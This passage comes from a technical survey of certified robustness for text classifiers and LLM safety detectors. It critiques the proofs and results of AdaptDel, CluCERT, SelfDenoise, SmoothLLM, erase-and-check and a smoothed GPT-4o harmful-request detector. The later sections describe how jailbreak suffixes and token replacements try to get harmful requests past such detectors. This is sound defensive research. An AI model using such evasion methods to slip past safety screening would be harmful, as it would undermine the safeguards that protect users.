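where p_min is the lowest rate allowed and k is the number of words to keep on average. They choose k so that a text of average length gets the rate p_min. If the sorting firm's messages average a hundred words and p_min is 0.9, then k is ten. A 400-word complaint gets a rate of 0.975, and the model still sees about ten words of it. Against substitutions alone, which leave the length and so the rate unchanged, its ceiling rises from 6 to 27. Without the minimum, a twenty-word message would get a rate of 0.5, at which nothing can be certified.

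Because the deletion rate varies with the text's length, an inserted word raises the rate for all the other words too. This invalidates a step in the proof, since the argument about "smells" and "reeks" assumed that both texts produce each shortened copy with the same relative frequency once the extra words are gone.

Take the hundred-word message and insert one word. Under a fixed rate of 0.9, every copy that the original could produce becomes exactly 0.9 times as likely, because the new word has to disappear as well. Under the length-dependent rule the factor varies with how much of the text survives:

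| Words left in the copy | Fixed rate of 0.9 | Length-dependent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The vote count gives the total for "urgent" but not how those votes were spread across short and long copies. If most of them came from fifteen-word copies, the insertion does more damage than the fixed-rate formula allows for. A sound proof has to assume the most harmful spread consistent with the count.

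Huang and colleagues find this worst case by treating it as a knapsack problem, which means choosing items under a constraint on their total weight. Each possible copy is an item. Its weight is its probability under the received text, and its value is its probability under the edited text. The goal is to collect enough weight to account for the observed votes at the lowest total value. Taking the copies with the lowest ratio of value to weight first gives a safe answer. For an insertion, the longest copies have the lowest ratio.

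The answer depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their common subsequence, so the program can try every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions totaling one edit, then two, and so on, until one might flip the label. The radius no longer has a one-line formula, but the search takes less than 5% of the running time.

A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and uses training data to search for the best number of words to keep for each group. The search took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one graphics processor.

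### What the longer certificates are worth

The experiments again used RoBERTa, with 1,000 shortened copies of each text to choose the label and 4,000 more to certify it. The confidence level was 95% for each text. The datasets were SpamAssassin, IMDB, LUN and Yelp reviews. The Yelp task is to predict a rating from one to five stars. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by the mean certified radius, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

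| Dataset | Average words | No smoothing | CERT-ED, rate 0.9 | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 134 | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of over 50% in the mean radius, but the gains varied widely. The simple length rule raised the radius by 14% to 32% over CERT-ED. The large gains came from AdaptDel+, which more than doubled the radius on spam and unreliable news. On Yelp and IMDB, the longest quarter of the texts gained the most from the improvement.

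They also report, more strikingly, that the certified region (all texts within the certified radius) grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude at the median. This is correct, but it mostly reflects how quickly the number of possible texts grows with each edit. The count assumes a vocabulary of 50,265 words. A 228-word email has about 23 million neighbours at an edit distance of one, since an attacker can put any of those words in any position. Each further edit multiplies the total by roughly a million or more, so 30 orders of magnitude amount to about five more edits. On SpamAssassin, the median region grew from about 10^39 texts to about 10^73. There are some 10^1072 possible sequences of 228 words, and nearly all the texts in either region are gibberish that no attacker would send.

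The choice of baseline also exaggerates the gain. The figure of 30 orders of magnitude compares AdaptDel+ with a fixed deletion rate of 0.9, but CERT-ED also tested a fixed rate of 0.95. On SpamAssassin, that rate had already reached a median region of 10^67 texts with 97.8% accuracy, while AdaptDel+ reached 10^73 with 96.9%. On LUN, the fixed rate reached 10^61 with 96.1%, while AdaptDel+ reached 10^67 with 95.1%. Against this stronger baseline, AdaptDel+ gains about one edit at the median and loses about one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the 30 orders of magnitude come from deleting more words, which a fixed rate can also do. The case for adapting the rate is stronger for collections with a wide range of lengths, where no single rate suits both short and long texts.

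AdaptDel's larger certificates did not make the classifier harder to fool in practice, either. In attacks on 200 texts from each of three datasets, AdaptDel and CERT-ED did about equally well. TextFooler, which swaps important words for similar ones, reduced AdaptDel's accuracy on film reviews to 48.5% and CERT-ED's to 53.0%.

### Edits are not meanings

The AdaptDel paper acknowledges that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that keep the meaning of a text. The certificate covers inserting "not" before "recommend" in a review, although this single edit reverses the verdict. It doesn't cover rewording the whole review, which may take a hundred edits even if the meaning stays the same.

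How much this matters depends on the task. Huang and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a review can depend on one adjective, whereas signs of fake news tend to appear throughout an article. Their results are consistent with this, since at a deletion rate of 0.9 the median radius was two for film reviews and six for spam. The small radius for reviews is only partly a weakness of the method, because a good sentiment classifier should change its answer when someone inserts "not". A radius of ten on such a task would be reason to suspect that the classifier was ignoring important words.

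For the sorting firm, "gas" and "leak" may matter as much as "not" does in a review. The firm could have staff make the fewest edits that turn real urgent messages into routine ones, then compare the number of edits with the certified radius. If two edits are usually enough, a certified radius of five is too large for the task.

An edit-distance certificate does not replace SAFER's either. An attacker who swaps thirty words of a review for synonyms from SAFER's list stays within SAFER's threat model but is far outside an edit-distance radius of five. A firm that worries about both kinds of attack would need both certificates, each with its own smoothed classifier and queries.

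### Training on shortened text

Every smoothed result in the table comes from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned (trained further) on texts with words missing. SAFER likewise trained on altered text, though for BERT it adjusted only the top layer. Huang and colleagues explain in the RS-Del paper that smoothing "generally performs poorly for conventionally-trained classifiers". Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model this way with little compute. Fine-tuning for CERT-ED on the film reviews took a little over two hours on one graphics processor.

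A customer of a closed service can fine-tune the chosen model only if the provider offers this. Without fine-tuning, the certificate is still valid, but the radius may be too small to be useful. At a deletion rate of 0.9, the firm's model would receive fragments such as "heater since the when gas I kitchen please a Tuesday". If it classified 70% of such fragments as urgent and the rest as routine, the radius would be two, even if the shares were known exactly.

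A large language model may well handle fragments better than RoBERTa would without the extra training, and the firm can explain in its prompt that most of the words are missing. The proof permits this because a fixed prompt is part of the base model. But the CERT-ED and AdaptDel experiments don't show how well this approach would work, since all their smoothed classifiers had the extra training.

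Cost is the other obstacle. At 5,000 copies per message, a firm with 5,000 messages a day would send 25 million queries a day, so researchers have since looked for cheaper tests with weaker guarantees. Shortening the text also saves less than it did for RoBERTa, because the firm must send its instructions with every ten-word fragment.

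## Having a language model repair the altered text before it answers

A customer who cannot train the model to read fragments can try turning the fragments back into sentences. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfDenoise, a method in which the same language model fills in the hidden words and then classifies the result. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind Text-CRS.) *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version with the same certified results and new attack tests. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses synonyms instead of the words the model fills in, and adds two filters.

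All three papers try to prevent the small radii that result when a model not trained on masked text misreads it. Ji and colleagues saw this misreading when they hid 30% of the words in attack prompts for Vicuna, an open chat model. For 8% to 14% of the prompts, depending on the attack, Vicuna replied that it did not understand the request. It never gave this reply when it repaired the prompts first.

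### One sentence through both methods

Suppose the sorting firm receives a twelve-word message. The table follows one altered copy through each method.

| Step | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The heater smells of gas and the pilot light keeps going out | The heater smells of gas and the pilot light keeps going out |
| Shorten | (no such step) | heater smells gas pilot light out |
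| Hide words | The ___ smells of gas ___ the pilot ___ keeps going out | heater ___ gas pilot ___ out |
| Repair | The stove smells of gas while the pilot flame keeps going out | heater reeks gas pilot lamp out |
| Filter | (no such step) | Keep the copy if it falls in the largest cluster |
| Classify | urgent | urgent |

SelfDenoise prompts the model to replace each blank with a suitable word and keep the sentence natural. It then prompts the model to label each copy and returns the majority label. If most of the words are missing, the model's guesses can change the meaning. For example, it might complete "The ___ smells ___" as "The kitchen smells wonderful". At masking rates of 70% and above, SelfDenoise therefore deletes the blanks and classifies the remaining words.

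CluCERT first asks a language model how important each word is, using several differently worded prompts, and keeps a fixed number of the top-ranked words. It fills the blanks from a list of synonyms and related words, which is faster than asking a language model. It then turns every copy into a vector that represents its meaning, clusters similar vectors, and counts only the votes from the largest cluster. Wang and colleagues expect that cluster to contain the copies that kept the original meaning, and the smaller clusters to contain the badly garbled ones.

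### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested SelfDenoise on Alpaca, an early open instruction-following model, without extra training. They certified 100 texts each from AG News and SST-2, the positive-or-negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, using 500 copies per text, and compared the results with RanMASK's plain masking on the same model. When an attacker could change 5% of the words, SelfDenoise's certified accuracy was 11.5% higher on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These must be relative gains, because with 100 texts a difference in percentage points would be a whole number. For example, a rise from 52 texts to 58 is 11.5%.

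The language model's guesses probably had little to do with these gains. For each share of changed words, Zhang and colleagues chose the masking rate that worked best on separate validation texts:

| Share of words changed | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 50% |
| 2% | 20% | 50% |
| 3% | 30% | 70% |
| 4% | 30% | 80% |
| 5% | 70% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |

An AG News story averages 38 words, so 2% of it is less than one word and 3% is just over one. An SST-2 sentence typically has about 19 words, so one word is about 5% of it. On both datasets, the best rate jumps to 70% or more roughly where the attacker can first change a whole word. SelfDenoise deletes the blanks at those rates, so the gains at 5% come from deleting blanks rather than leaving them in place. This fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that too many blank markers confuse a model.

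Filling in the blanks did help in tests with real attacks. These tests hid only 5% of the words and let the attacker change up to 10%. Compared with plain masking, repair raised accuracy under DeepWordBug, which misspells words, from 58% to 70% on AG News and from 52.5% to 64.5% on SST-2. But with so little masking, a changed word is visible in 95% of the copies and no certificate is possible, so these results show resistance only to particular attacks.

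Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 through its interface for their certificates, with 2,000 examples per dataset and 1,000 copies of each example. They added GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in which the final number is the label. They used the shortened texts for every method they compared. The table gives the average certified radius in words.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
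| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

An average radius can hide large differences between texts, and *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against using it. Wang and colleagues also report how widely the radii vary. For CluCERT, the average and the spread together imply that at least 50% of the SST-2 texts had a radius of one or more and at most 18% had a radius of five or more. The corresponding limits are 62% and 70% for AG News, and 47% and 9% for GSM8K. These limits assume that the published radii are valid.

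### When repair leaves the proof intact

The masking proof relies on the original and altered texts producing identical copies whenever the mask hides every changed word. The proof still holds with repair if the repair step uses only the masked copy and a fixed prompt, because identical masked copies then have the same chance of each repair, and so of each label. Repair and classification together serve as the base model in the proof.

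*MaskPure* gives an explicit proof for a version where BERT fills the blanks, assuming the same masked copy always gets the same repair. Random repairs are also acceptable if their probabilities depend only on the masked copy. But the firm must repair each copy in a separate request. If it put twenty copies into one prompt to save money, the model could fill a blank in one copy with a word visible in another, so an attacker's word could spread to copies that were supposed to hide it.

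Repair can bring the vote closer to unanimous, but it cannot raise the maximum radius, because the attacker can still affect the same share of copies. It may also partly replace training on masked text. At a masking rate of 70%, *MaskPure* reports 93.1% accuracy and a median radius of two words on AG News, with a classifier that had never been trained on masked text. RanMASK, which did train on it, had 94.5% accuracy and the same published radius, though with a different base model.

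CluCERT's repair violates the condition. The proof in its appendix treats two copies as identical whenever the mask hides all the changed words, but the method fills each blank with a word related to the one it hid. In the heater message, "reeks" appears because the hidden word was "smells". If an attacker had changed "smells" to "sings", the same blank might contain "hums". The attacker's word then influences even the copies that hide it, so no copies are guaranteed to match.

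SAFER can substitute related words because its guarantee covers only listed synonyms, but Wang and colleagues claim a guarantee against any replacement word. To justify that claim, they would have to choose substitutes without using the hidden word, for example from the visible words alone.

### The factor that shrinks the attacker's allowance

Let p be the lower bound on the winning label's vote share, and Δ the share of copies that show at least one of d changed words. RanMASK certifies d words if

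p - βΔ > 1/2.

Zeng and colleagues point out that some copies showing a changed word may not have voted for the winning label even before the attack, so changing them cannot take votes away from that label. They define β as the winning label's share of the votes among copies of the original text that show at least one attacked position. Levine and Feizi's worst-case proof corresponds to β = 1. The inequality is also correct when the exact value of β is used.

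The value of β depends on which positions the attacker chooses. A valid certificate needs a β at least as high as the true share for every choice, and there are more than 75 million ways to choose five positions out of a hundred. Instead of checking them all, Zeng and colleagues chose positions at random and averaged the results. The average was almost exactly the overall vote share, so they used that share as β.

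That agreement is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any model. Every mask that leaves k words visible has the same chance of exposing a randomly chosen set of d positions, so β averaged over all such sets equals the overall vote share. But the attacker will choose the most damaging set, for which β is at least the average and usually higher. The estimate is therefore the lowest value that a valid factor could have.

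This can go wrong with the heater message. Suppose the message has a hundred words, ten of them visible in each copy, and four words matter most: "heater", "smells", "gas" and "leak". At least one of the four is visible in 34.8% of the copies, and the model labels all of those urgent. It also labels 70% of the other copies urgent, so the share of all copies labeled urgent is 0.804.

- With β = 0.804, the attacker's allowance for four words is 0.280. That leaves 0.524, so the method certifies four words.
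- With β = 1, the allowance is 0.348. That leaves 0.456, so the method certifies only three.

If an attacker replaces those four words and every copy that shows a replacement is classified as "routine", "urgent" keeps 45.6% of the votes and loses, so the certificate for four words was false.

Zeng and colleagues justify β by observing that hiding some of the attacker's words often restores the correct label. This may well be true of attacked texts, but β describes the original text. When a few words decide the label, as in many reviews, the worst choice of positions is likely to be much worse than the average one.

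*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives the worst case for masking from the vote share alone and subtracts the full allowance. Justifying a smaller factor requires further evidence about how the votes depend on position. Even so, *RobustMask* estimates its version of β by sampling.

The estimate usually makes only a small difference to the radius. With ten of a hundred words visible, it leaves the radius unchanged at a vote share of 0.95 and adds one word at 0.8 or 0.7. It cannot explain why RanMASK has a median radius of one word at masking rates of 50% and below, because if β equals p, the left side of the inequality becomes p(1 - Δ), which cannot exceed one half when each word is visible in at least half the copies.

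A counting error appears to explain this. The published procedure raises d until the test fails and then returns that d, which is one more than the largest value that passed. When Huang and colleagues ran RanMASK on AG News for CERT-ED, they found median radii of two, four and four at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, while the original RanMASK paper reports three, five and five. Zhang and colleagues define the radius correctly in their text but refer readers to the same procedure for the details of SelfDenoise's certificates.

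CluCERT defines its factor γ as the highest probability, over all texts, attacks and masks, that a visible change alters the prediction. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single altered copy with a different label makes γ equal to 1. The appendix then replaces γ with the winning label's vote share, assuming that the model's vote on the original text is roughly independent of whether an attacked position is visible. The heater example violates that assumption. With more than two labels, CluCERT's test also has to limit how many votes a rival label can gain, and the winner's vote share doesn't limit that.

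The GSM8K results are hard to reconcile with the formula, which can certify even one changed word only if each word is hidden in more than half the copies, whether the factor is 1 or the vote share. In a problem about three boxes of eight pencils, the "eight" would then be missing from most copies, yet the correct answer would have to win the vote clearly. This might be possible if the substitutes reveal the hidden numbers, for instance by replacing "eight" with "8". GPT-3.5 may also have seen these public problems in training. Even a valid radius of one would be undesirable here, because it would guarantee the same answer when "eight" is changed to "nine", although the correct answer changes.

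### Shortening and clustering depend on the text received

CluCERT masks the shortened message and calculates the radius for it. Wang and colleagues say this makes the guarantee match the core meaning of the text. But the attacker edits the full message, and the edits can change which words are left after shortening.

Suppose an attacker changes "smells" to "sings" in the twelve-word message. The language model might rank "sings" as unimportant and retain "keeps" instead, so that "heater smells gas pilot light out" becomes "heater gas pilot light keeps out". The two shortened texts differ in four of their six positions, although the attacker changed only one word, so a radius of three for the shortened text would not cover this attack.

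For the certificate to apply to the full message, the firm would need a proven limit on how many positions in the shortened text can change when an attacker changes d words in the original. If the firm simply kept the first fifty words, d replacements would change at most d positions, but no such limit is known for a language model's ranking of the words. The firm could avoid the problem by masking the full message first and shortening each copy separately, which would make the shortening part of the base model, but it would then need to rank the words again for every copy.

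Clustering is harder to fix because whether a copy counts depends on all the other copies. Suppose five changed words are visible in 42% of the copies. The other 58% are the same before and after the attack, and they split into an "urgent" cluster (34% of all copies) and a "routine" cluster (24%).

| | Urgent cluster | Routine cluster | Result after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message: the 42% join the urgent cluster | 76% | 24% | 100% urgent |
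| Attacked message: the 42% join the routine cluster | 34% | 66% | 100% routine |

Without clustering, the firm would subtract 42 points from 76, get 34 and correctly abstain. With clustering, it subtracts 42 from 100, gets 58 and certifies a label that the attack can reverse. This happens even when the factor is 1 and the repair step meets the proof's requirements.

Wang and colleagues prove that if clustering increases the winning label's share and reduces the others, the radius from their formula grows. The proof applies the old allowance Δ to the new shares without showing that Δ still limits how much an attacker can change them. In the table, the urgent share goes from 100% to zero. The filter also invalidates the usual Clopper-Pearson calculation, since the surviving votes are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution.

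Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, studied a similar problem with images. They looked at methods that choose the amount of noise separately for each image, and found that most lacked a valid proof. Certifying an image requires checking the noise level that the method would use for every possible altered version, and these levels can hardly differ. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and a winning share of 99.9%, two images cannot be certified against each other if one gets less than 95.3% of the other's noise. AdaptDel also adjusts to the received text, but its deletion rate depends only on length, so Huang and colleagues could check every case. CluCERT's clusters depend on the meaning of every copy, so no comparable check is available.

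A filter that judges each copy on its own would be safe, as long as the copies it rejects stay in the total. The firm could ask the model to answer "unclear" when a repaired copy makes no sense, and count that as another label. If "urgent" gets 70% of all copies, "routine" 10% and "unclear" 20%, the firm has to calculate the certificate from 0.70, even though "urgent" got 87.5% of the clear answers.

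SelfDenoise needs fewer changes. Its certificates would be valid with separate requests, a factor of 1 and a corrected count, though some radii would be smaller than the published method gives. At high masking rates, SelfDenoise already deletes the blanks, so the firm could delete each word independently and use the CERT-ED formula, which also covers insertions and deletions.

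## Certifying a harmful-request detector built on GPT-4o

Companies that run chatbots often screen requests with a detector, a second model that classifies each request as harmful or safe. An attacker gains from making a harmful request look safe but has almost no reason to make a safe one look harmful, so only the "harmful" label needs a certificate.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025, revised in 2026), Huanran Chen and colleagues use this asymmetry to certify a detector built on GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model. They turned to proofs partly because most of the deterministic defences they tested failed almost completely against attackers with full access to the system.

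### Two earlier guarantees for the same task

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a request, changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each at random, and checks whether the chatbot's replies are harmful. It then returns a reply that agrees with the majority. Its guarantee applies to attacks that append a string of characters to a harmful request. It assumes that the string is "k-unstable", meaning the attack fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters change. Given k and the lengths of the request and the string, a counting argument gives the probability that the attack fails on most copies.

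Nobody can check this assumption for a string they haven't seen. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it with known attacks on two open models and found that success rates declined gradually as more characters changed. For Llama 2, one fitted curve levels off at about 1.3% instead of zero. They therefore allow a small share of the altered strings to keep working, and estimate that share from measured attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it applies only to attacks like those they measured.

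Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) present erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. The method runs a detector on the request and on every version with up to d tokens erased from the end, and it labels the request harmful if the detector flags any of them. If an attacker adds six tokens to the end of a harmful request and d is at least six, one of the versions checked is the original request. If the detector flags the original, erase-and-check will therefore label the longer text harmful too.

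With Llama 2 as the detector, the method certified 92% of harmful requests for every value of d. It also labeled 97% of safe requests correctly when it erased up to 20 tokens. A majority vote over the same versions of a request could certify at most ten added tokens, because a longer addition could change more than half of those versions.

For a 30-token text, 21 checks cover up to 20 tokens added at the end, but covering even six tokens inserted anywhere in the text takes 768,212 checks. Erase-and-check also covers only additions, because erasing tokens cannot restore a word of the original request that the attacker has replaced.

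### Filling the vote share in the worst order

Chen and colleagues certify their detector against token replacements. The detector first replaces each token, with probability 0.1, by another token chosen at random. A small language model trained to undo such noise then restores the text, and GPT-4o classifies the result as harmful or not. Together, these two models form the base model. A request's score is the share of all its possible altered copies that the base model labels harmful.

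Let x be the original request and x′ a version in which the attacker has replaced d tokens. Let p(z|x) be the probability that the noise turns x into the copy z, and let f(z), a number from 0 to 1, be the probability that the base model flags z. The defender has measured the score v of the original and wants to know how low the score of x′ could be. Since f is unknown, the proof considers every f that fits the measurement:

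minimise Σ f(z) p(z|x′), subject to Σ f(z) p(z|x) = v.

This is the knapsack problem from AdaptDel, where each copy z has weight p(z|x) and value p(z|x′), and the total weight to collect is v.

The solution is to take the copies in increasing order of the ratio p(z|x′)/p(z|x), which measures how much more likely each copy is under the attacked request than under the original. Any other selection can be improved by swapping a little weight from a copy with a high ratio for the same weight from a copy with a lower one, which reduces the total value without changing the total weight. The last copies may fit only in part, which is allowed because f can be a fraction.

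Suppose the request is "How do I forge a fake passport", each word is one token, and the attacker replaces "fake" with "lost". The noise affects the other positions the same way in both requests, so only this position matters. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the copies fall into three groups.

| Word in the changed position | Probability under the original | Probability under the attacked request | Ratio |
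|---|---|---|---|
| "fake" | 0.900000 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Any third word | 0.099998 | 0.099998 | 1 |
| "lost" | 0.000002 | 0.900000 | 452,304 |

If the original request has a score of 0.95, the first group accounts for 0.90 of it and adds almost nothing to the attacked score. The remaining 0.05 comes from the second group, where each unit of weight adds one unit of value. The attacked request is therefore certain to score at least about 0.05.

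If the attacker also replaces "forge", the copies that still contain at least one of the two original words have a combined weight of about 0.99. The whole 0.95 could come from those copies, so the attacked request's score could be practically zero.

In general, if the noise changes each token with probability β, a request with d replaced tokens keeps a score of about

v - (1 - β^d).

This formula is exact for masking, and the sorting firm used it. At the noise rates used here, random tokens give a guarantee at least as strong as masking does at the same score, but the difference is tiny because the vocabulary is so large. The bound depends only on the number of replaced tokens, so the defender does not need to search for the attacker's best choice of words. The defender can also safely use a lower confidence bound in place of v, because a lower score never produces a stronger guarantee.

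In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the same ordering from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. They extend it to requests that combine text with an image, which can be harmful together even when each is harmless alone. They also show that separate certificates for the text and the image don't guarantee robustness for the pair, since an attack can stay within both limits and still change the joint label.

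### Why the vote share allows no better bound

The knapsack solution is a possible base model. In the passport example, it flags every copy that contains "fake", none that contain "lost", and half of those with any other word in that position. It scores 0.95 on the original request and about 0.05 on the attacked one. Someone who knows only that the original score was 0.95 can't rule out this model, and any guarantee above its score on the attacked request would be false for it.

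GPT-4o presumably behaves nothing like this, but showing that takes more information than one score. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the scores of several related requests and requiring f to fit all of them, which would exclude many implausible models. This would turn the knapsack into a larger optimisation problem that they do not yet have a practical way to solve. Assuming that the base model always gives the same copy the same label might also tighten the bound, but the exact calculation can involve exponentially many items, and they did not use it in their experiments.

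### Fifty requests, a million copies each

The test set consists of 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. For each one, Chen and colleagues labeled a million altered copies and computed a lower bound on the request's score at 99% confidence. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

| Noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Annotated ceiling |
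|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Random tokens | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Random characters | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

The table gives average certified radii, in tokens for the first two rows and in characters for the last. The last row applies the proof to SmoothLLM's kind of noise without SmoothLLM's k-unstable assumption. With random tokens, the GPT-4o detector has an average radius of 2.02 tokens. Kumar and colleagues count an average of 16 tokens in AdvBench's harmful requests, so this radius is about one token in eight. The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions.

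A separate test with Llama 3 gave an average radius of 6.41 for attacks on the end of a request. According to the paper's revision, this radius counts replacements within a region made up of the end of the request and some added padding, and does not certify arbitrary suffixes of that length. The original abstract had described it as a suffix length.

### A threshold of 0.000046

Under a majority vote, every request in the table would have had a radius of zero, because at a noise rate of 0.1, replacing one token can lower the score by 0.90. The sorting firm avoided this problem by masking 90% of the words, but that would leave fewer than two words of a sixteen-token request.

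Chen and colleagues instead lower the score at which the detector counts a request as harmful from 0.5 to 0.000046, so one flagged copy in about 21,700 is enough. Erase-and-check similarly acts on a single flagged version.

The threshold comes from tests on harmless questions from MTBench, a set of prompts for evaluating chatbots, with 100,000 noisy copies of each question. GPT-4o and the other detectors had instructions to label anything unclear as safe. If none of the 100,000 copies is labeled "harmful", the Clopper-Pearson bound puts the true share with that label below 1 - 0.01^(1/100,000), or 0.000046, at 99% confidence. Because the threshold depends on the size of the calibration sample, a million copies without a flag would have justified a threshold ten times lower and therefore a larger maximum radius.

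The same questions were used to choose the threshold and to check it. The paper acknowledges that this does not establish the rate of false alarms on other harmless requests.

The threshold also determines how many queries the detector needs in use. The certificate guarantees that the score of an attacked request stays above 0.000046, but the operator still has to measure that score. If the score is just above the threshold, the operator needs about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of seeing at least one flag, far more than a chatbot can process for each request.

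Fewer copies are enough for some attacked requests. When two tokens have changed, 1% of the copies hide both, so the guaranteed score can be as high as about 0.01, and about 460 copies then give the same 99% chance. But the operator doesn't know how many tokens an attacker has changed, and so has to plan for the low end of the range.

Acting on a single flag among 100,000 copies can also cause false alarms. A harmless request passes 99% of the time only if its true score is below about 0.0000001. The calibration shows only that the score is probably below 0.000046, and a harmless request just under that limit would trigger an alarm about 99% of the time. Taking many more copies and counting the flags would better separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but would cost even more.

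### Why the radius disappears at 0.1

Chen and colleagues recalculated the radii from the stored votes for 150 combinations of request and detector, across Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, to show how much the threshold matters. The last column below follows from the masking formula, which allows a radius of d only if β^d is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Average radius, masked tokens | Average radius, random tokens | Largest possible radius, masked tokens |
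|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the noise rate of 0.1 used in these tests, certifying one replaced token at a threshold of 0.1 would require a perfect score, which no finite sample can prove. At a noise rate of 0.25, a score above 0.85 would be enough for the same threshold.

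Random tokens differ slightly because every text is a possible noisy copy of every other. If the base model flagged every possible copy, it would flag every copy of any attacked request, and the radius would be unlimited. But a million unanimous votes guarantee only 0.099997 after one replacement. Reaching 0.1 would take about 2.3 million, and the votes on most requests are not close to unanimous anyway.

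The radii are also unevenly distributed, which the averages don't show. With masked tokens, each of the first three increases in the threshold rules out another radius, first four, then three, then two, and lowers the average by about a quarter of a token. This suggests that the same quarter of the combinations loses one token each time, so about a quarter have a radius of four, nearly all the others have a radius of one or zero, and hardly any have two or three. If the GPT-4o results split in the same way, an average of 2.02 means that about a third of the requests have a radius of four and most of the rest have a radius of one.

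If the observed shares had stayed the same, 100,000 copies would have given the same average radius as a million. With 10,000 copies, the average would have fallen to 1.39 for masked tokens, because 10,000 votes can't support a radius of four even if they are unanimous.

### The words that carry the meaning

The annotated ceiling of 2.12 is an estimate of how large the radius should be. Replacing two words turns "How do I forge a fake passport" into the harmless "How do I renew a lost passport". A detector that labels both correctly can't have a radius of two on the first question.

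Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed before the request stops being harmful. Here K is two, because either "forge" or "fake" is enough to show the intent. A detector that always agrees with human judgment has a radius of at most K - 1. They marked the critical tokens in all 50 requests themselves and found an average K of 3.12, which gives the ceiling of 2.12. They collected no independent annotations, so the small gap between 2.02 and 2.12 depends on their own judgments. Comparing averages also doesn't show that each request's radius is within its own ceiling.

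A detector can exceed this ceiling by wrongly flagging harmless text. The average radius rose to 2.76 when GPT-4o restored the masked tokens and Llama 3 labeled the text. GPT-4o can infer a harmful request from its context, so the system may flag a text even after the harmful words are gone. Any radius above a request's true ceiling guarantees false alarms on harmless rewrites of that request, the same problem as with the review classifier whose label doesn't change when "not" is inserted.

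### The information that noise destroys

The second ceiling on the radius comes from the noise. With probability β^K, the noise changes all K critical tokens. If the detector never flags such copies, the score can't exceed 1 - β^K. For the passport request, this limit is 0.99 at a noise rate of 0.1. A radius of two requires a score of about 0.99005, so the noise ceiling is one, the same as the ceiling from meaning.

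The two ceilings diverge as requests get longer. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated each AdvBench request up to five times and certified the results with Llama 3 at a noise rate of 0.25. To remove the meaning of a repeated request, an attacker has to change the critical words in every repetition, so K grows in proportion to the number of repetitions.

| Repetitions | Certified radius, random tokens | Ceiling from noise | Ceiling from meaning | Gap between the ceilings |
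|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 | 6.64 |

The certified radius stays within about 1.3 tokens of the noise ceiling throughout, so a better detector would increase it little. Most of the gap between the radius and the ceiling set by meaning comes from the smoothing method.

The formula for the ceiling suggests that noise destroys a request's meaning less often as the request gets longer, which raises the highest possible score. At a noise rate of 0.25, the chance of changing both critical words in a single passport request is about 6%, but the chance of changing all ten in five repetitions is about one in a million. The paper gives the opposite explanation, that noise is more likely to remove the necessary information from a longer request.

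The shrinking overlap between the copies of the original request and those of the attacked request limits the radius. With masking, the overlap is β^d, which is 0.00006 for seven tokens, just above the threshold, and 0.000015 for eight, below it. A noise rate of 0.25 therefore limits the masking radius to seven, however many times the request is repeated. At a rate of 0.1 the limit is four, and the measured averages for five repetitions level off just below it, at 3.88 for masked tokens and 3.94 for random ones.

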